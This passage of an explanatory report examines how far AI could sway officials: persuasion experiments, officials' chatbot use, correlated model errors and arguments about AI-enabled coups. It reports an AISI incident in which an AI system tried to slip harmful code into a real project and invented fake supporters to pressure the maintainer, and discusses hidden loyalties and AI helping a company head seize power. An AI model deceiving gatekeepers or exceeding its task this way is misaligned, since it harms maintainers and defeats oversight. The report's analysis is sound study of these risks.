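The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters mainly because they supplied more information. They wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their views. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

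In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about seven pence compared with the control group, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

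### Why a minister is harder to persuade

The researchers paid volunteers to spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's arguments. A minister's office decides who gets that much of the minister's time, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that a very persuasive AI system may still be unable to reach the people it wants to persuade. Nobody in the experiments argued the other side, but a minister also hears from civil servants, rival lobbies and the party. A minister who changes position may also lose allies or the job, whereas participants risked nothing by changing a rating.

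Additional information is probably less useful to an official, too. Marci Harris, whose non-profit trains congressional staff to use AI, says that staff are already overwhelmed and that AI is making this worse, because lobbyists and constituents now send longer and more detailed material (Quartz, 2026). The college lobbyist's research reports had no detectable effect on legislators. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue.

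Timing is another obstacle, because most of the effect of a single conversation with an official will have gone if the vote takes place ten months later. An agent could keep talking to the official, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

The results are more relevant to voters. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. If AI can also persuade constituents to phone their representatives, an agent might achieve some of the 12-point effect that constituents' calls had in Michigan. Legislators would probably give such calls less weight once they suspected an organised campaign, as they may already do with AI-written letters.

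### An AI system that invented supporters

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, saw a more aggressive form of persuasion in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one of several AI systems given a difficult computer-security exercise tried to get harmful code into a real software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the system to deceive anyone.

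AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it had set up some tasks incorrectly. It can't yet say how likely such actions would be elsewhere, or how far the system believed it was in a fictional test. It found no evidence of real harm, but warned that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

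Like a veto player, the maintainer had to approve the change. One system controlled all the invented supporters, who were meant to look like several people with independent opinions. This kind of influence can collapse at once, because a target who discovers one false identity has reason to doubt the others. The incident is better evidence that AI systems will sometimes try to pressure a gatekeeper than that they would succeed with a minister, who usually knows the people whose opinions matter.

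### How many officials use chatbots

An AI adviser that officials already consult can reach them without going through a minister's office. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that both chambers of the US Congress allow chatbots for official work. The House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, and about half are in use. Staff use chatbots to draft amendments, suggest witnesses and write questions for hearings. House rules forbid using a chatbot to finalise legislation, but most of the staff interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case where they had been enforced.

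Surveys and software that detects AI-written text give a rough idea of how common this is elsewhere. Researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in late 2025, and 112 replied, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Euronews (2026) reports on a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Decker ran the Congressional Record through a commercial detector in *Who Uses AI in Congress?* Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues built their own detector for written statements in the UK Parliament and motions in the Swedish parliament in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026).

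| Group or text | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US federal judges | Have used AI in their judicial work | Over 60% |
| US federal judges | Use it every week or every day | 22% |
| Public servants in ten countries | Use AI | 74% |
| Documents in the Congressional Record, over three months | Detector labels them AI-generated | 25% |
| UK parliamentary statements, 2026 | Detector flags at least one paragraph | Over 15% |
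| Swedish parliamentary motions, 2026 | Detector flags at least one paragraph | Over 9% |

Only 112 judges replied, so the 60% figure could be off by nine points by chance alone, and judges who use AI may have been more or less willing to answer than others. Detectors also make mistakes. Even so, the figures leave little doubt that officials now use chatbots widely.

The figures don't show that officials let chatbots decide anything. In the Congressional Record, the detector labelled about 26% of the written additions as largely AI-written, but only 3% of floor speeches. The additions are mostly congratulations and commentary. Decker found that AI-written texts were more socially progressive than other texts by members of the same party, but found no such pattern in substantive bills. He suspects the difference comes from the models' writing style and which texts members leave to AI.

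Rules on AI use vary widely among courts and governments. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that a third of the federal judges in the study permit or encourage AI in their chambers, while 20% prohibit it. Irish civil servants may use some AI tools, but not to generate answers to legislators' questions (Hosford, 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*). Japan, by contrast, is testing an application that drafts such answers and predicts legislators' follow-up questions, according to UA.News' *Japan tests AI app for officials’ parliamentary responses*. The application runs on a platform open to about 180,000 government employees, though officials must still approve every answer.

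An AI adviser's reach also depends on who listens to it. If a president trusts a chatbot, it may have more influence through that one user than through a thousand junior staff. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* says that in October 2026 two senior House Democrats asked the White House about press reports that President Trump had spent hours talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company. He had reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president. The press reports remain unconfirmed. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has said publicly that he checked a point with Google's Gemini before answering critics, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

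### Whether different models make different mistakes

Officials who use different chatbots may not be getting independent advice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

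The comparison with random choice makes the models look somewhat more alike than they are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met would also agree more than a third of the time. But better models tend to make the same mistakes, which suggests that progress may not make AI advisers more independent.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where zero means unrelated and one means perfectly matched. Averaging three forecasts with errors this similar reduces the typical error by about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent.

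This measure also overstates how much bias the models share, because all three are compared with the same outcome. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have identical errors, though caution might be all they had in common. The models are also several generations old.

Spiro looked for signs that people were absorbing the models' errors. After ChatGPT's launch, forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus moved toward the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than the models, so they have less reason than a busy legislative aide to defer to a model.

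### When a shared adviser becomes a common-cause failure

Three officials can use the same chatbot and still make independent checks if each reaches a conclusion first and uses the chatbot only to tidy the grammar. Their checks stop being independent when they all ask it for the same judgement, such as whether a contract's price is normal, and accept the answer without looking at anything else. If the model is wrong, its mistake is the root cause of the failure, and the officials' trust in it is the coupling factor that makes their checks fail together.

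Occasional checks on an AI adviser protect a city only if the adviser doesn't choose when they happen. Suppose a city's lawyer, auditor and anti-corruption office all show their contracts to the same adviser, which overlooks 5% of the crooked ones. Any of the three would spot a crooked contract by reading the invoices. If nobody reads them, 5% of the crooked contracts get through. If each official independently reads the invoices for half of the contracts, all three rely on the adviser only one time in eight, so about 0.6% get through. But if the officials read the invoices only when the adviser raises a concern, 5% get through again, because all three skip the contracts it overlooked.

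Using several AI suppliers protects better against one company secretly slanting its model than against unintended mistakes that all the models share. The European Parliament is introducing a platform with models from Meta, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic (Collins 2026, *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’*). If one company slanted its model, the others would probably not have the same slant, and an official who compared their answers might notice.

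A chatbot can give each user a different answer, so an agent that controlled a widely used one could in principle send a separate signal to every official, which no newspaper owner can do. There is no evidence that any supplier has done this to officials, and users who compared answers could expose it. A small example of central control is the House's version of Copilot, which will not write criticism of parties or politicians. That one setting limits what thousands of staff can do with it.

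### Seeing more and correcting faster

Montesinos's staff transcribed the news around the clock, and he had 25 screens in his office. AI can now do much of that work cheaply. Decker paid about $30 to have Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rate the ideology of bills and the Congressional Record on five dimensions, and the ratings agreed well with standard measures.

One Republican aide uses Claude to track and guide his dealings with the press, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He gave it years of contacts and text messages, and it built a record of every reporter he had dealt with, what he had offered them, what they had accepted and which exchanges had gone badly. Each new conversation updates the record. When his boss wanted a television interview about surveillance law, the aide asked Claude whether he had ever pitched the subject to a TV booker and immediately had the right person to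 call.

The aide could do this because he had been part of the conversations. An outside agent can read bills, speeches, votes and published comments, but not what a party leader promised a member in private or what a minister thinks but has not yet said. AI can find new wording in a draft rule within seconds, but the wording doesn't show whose pressure led to the change.

AI also doesn't create more votes to learn from. An agent that talks to voters can compare thousands of conversations to find out which arguments work, but most legislatures have only one Speaker and too few members for that kind of comparison.

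How much AI shortens a delay depends on what causes the delay. AI can speed up reading and analysis, but comment periods, court appeals, terms of office and elections take as long as before. Suppose a policy drifts randomly by one unit a month and each correction takes nine months, with one month spent on reading and analysis and eight spent waiting for the legislature. If AI cuts the first month to a day, the typical error falls only from 3 units to about 2.8. An agent trying to shape daily news coverage gains far more, because reading and analysis cause most of its delay.

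### The argument that AI removes the need for helpers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that a very small group could seize power, even in an established democracy, if AI became better than top human experts at tasks such as planning, persuasion and cyber attacks. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could build systems with hidden loyalties, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

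This argument is strongest about helpers, because people who refused to cooperate or exposed the scheme, such as Mcebisi Jonas and whoever leaked Montesinos's tape, badly damaged the captures in Peru and South Africa. Even if the voting rules stayed the same, an AI workforce loyal to one person would remove most of this risk for an agent.

Nothing in the evidence on officials' use of AI comes close to this, since judges, aides and civil servants use chatbots as assistants and still make the decisions themselves. Davidson and his co-authors say that all three risks depend on AI far more capable than today's, and that the risks from loyal workforces and hidden loyalties also require AI to be in use in key institutions such as the military. A coup is also a different goal from steering an institution that keeps working, because an agent that can use force doesn't need a valid law. An agent that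 wants one from Congress still needs 218 representatives, 60 senators and the president, however many clerks it has replaced.

The mathematician Alex Kastner, who contributes to the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has written a scenario in which an AI system helps the head of its company gain political power through persuasion. That system is superhuman at politics, but Kastner thinks a less capable one might be enough. It would need the political skill of the best humans, detailed knowledge of what everyone involved wants and knows, and coordinated influence over all of them.

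Detailed knowledge has the least support of these conditions. Even with his surveillance, Montesinos didn't foresee what one unbribed cable channel would do. An AI system would have to learn people's private intentions with far less access than he had, or find a way to get more. Coordination looks more plausible, since one system can keep track of thousands of conversations without contradicting itself. Kastner also says the company head's existing power and prestige matter. This fits Hungary and South Africa, where Orbán and Zuma began with the powers of high office.

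In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers what would happen if a government gave limited authority to an AI system far more capable than people. Courts, legislatures and auditors can check a central bank independently because each can understand roughly what the bank does. If none of them could understand the AI system, Rost argues, the checks would begin to fail together, since they all depend on the same ability to oversee it, which engineers would call the coupling factor.

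Rost offers no data for this conceptual argument. It is convincing for checks that depend on judging whether a decision is sound, such as an auditor's review of a budget model. It is weaker where someone can refuse without making that judgment. The software maintainer didn't have to be a better programmer than the AI system to reject its code, and a legislator who can't follow a 2,000-page bill can vote against it. South Africa's bond investors sold without waiting for proof of corruption. These defences protect the status quo, so they work against an agent that needs approval but do little against one that wants an agency to do nothing.

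### The argument that AI changes less than this

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If an error doubles every week, measuring the starting point ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only about three weeks. Closed-loop steering, which makes corrections as results come in, avoids much of this problem, but some political events allow no correction. After the tape of Montesinos's bribe aired, the majority he had bought fell before he could repair it, and Orbán couldn't adjust his campaign after people had voted.

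The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". They expect it to change institutions over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly and people keep control of important decisions. They also predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Officials adopted chatbots quickly, within about three years, but only about a fifth of US judges use AI every week, and AI has not visibly changed the bills that Congress considers. AI raised three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, but donors were giving up a bonus of at most £1, so the result does little to settle whether AI could persuade a senator to risk a seat.

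Opponents and watchdogs have AI too. Congress adopted it quickly partly to keep up with the executive branch, which it has to oversee, people familiar with the House's operations told The Washington Post in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. In the study of 98 lobbying issues, the side that spent more won only about half the time, perhaps because rivals answered each other's efforts. If both sides can produce good arguments cheaply, the advantages of AI may cancel out in the same way, at least where both sides are organised. For example, AI might let a consumer group produce a cost study it couldn't otherwise afford.

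Having the same AI tools as an agency doesn't give a watchdog the same access to information. An auditor with an excellent AI system still has to obtain the invoices, and the House Democrats who wanted to know how the president used a chatbot had to ask the White House. Watchdogs that rely on the same models as the agencies they oversee may also miss the same things. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of every dispute argue through a few companies' models, those companies gain power even when everyone has equal access to the models, because they can decide which positions their models will produce arguments for.
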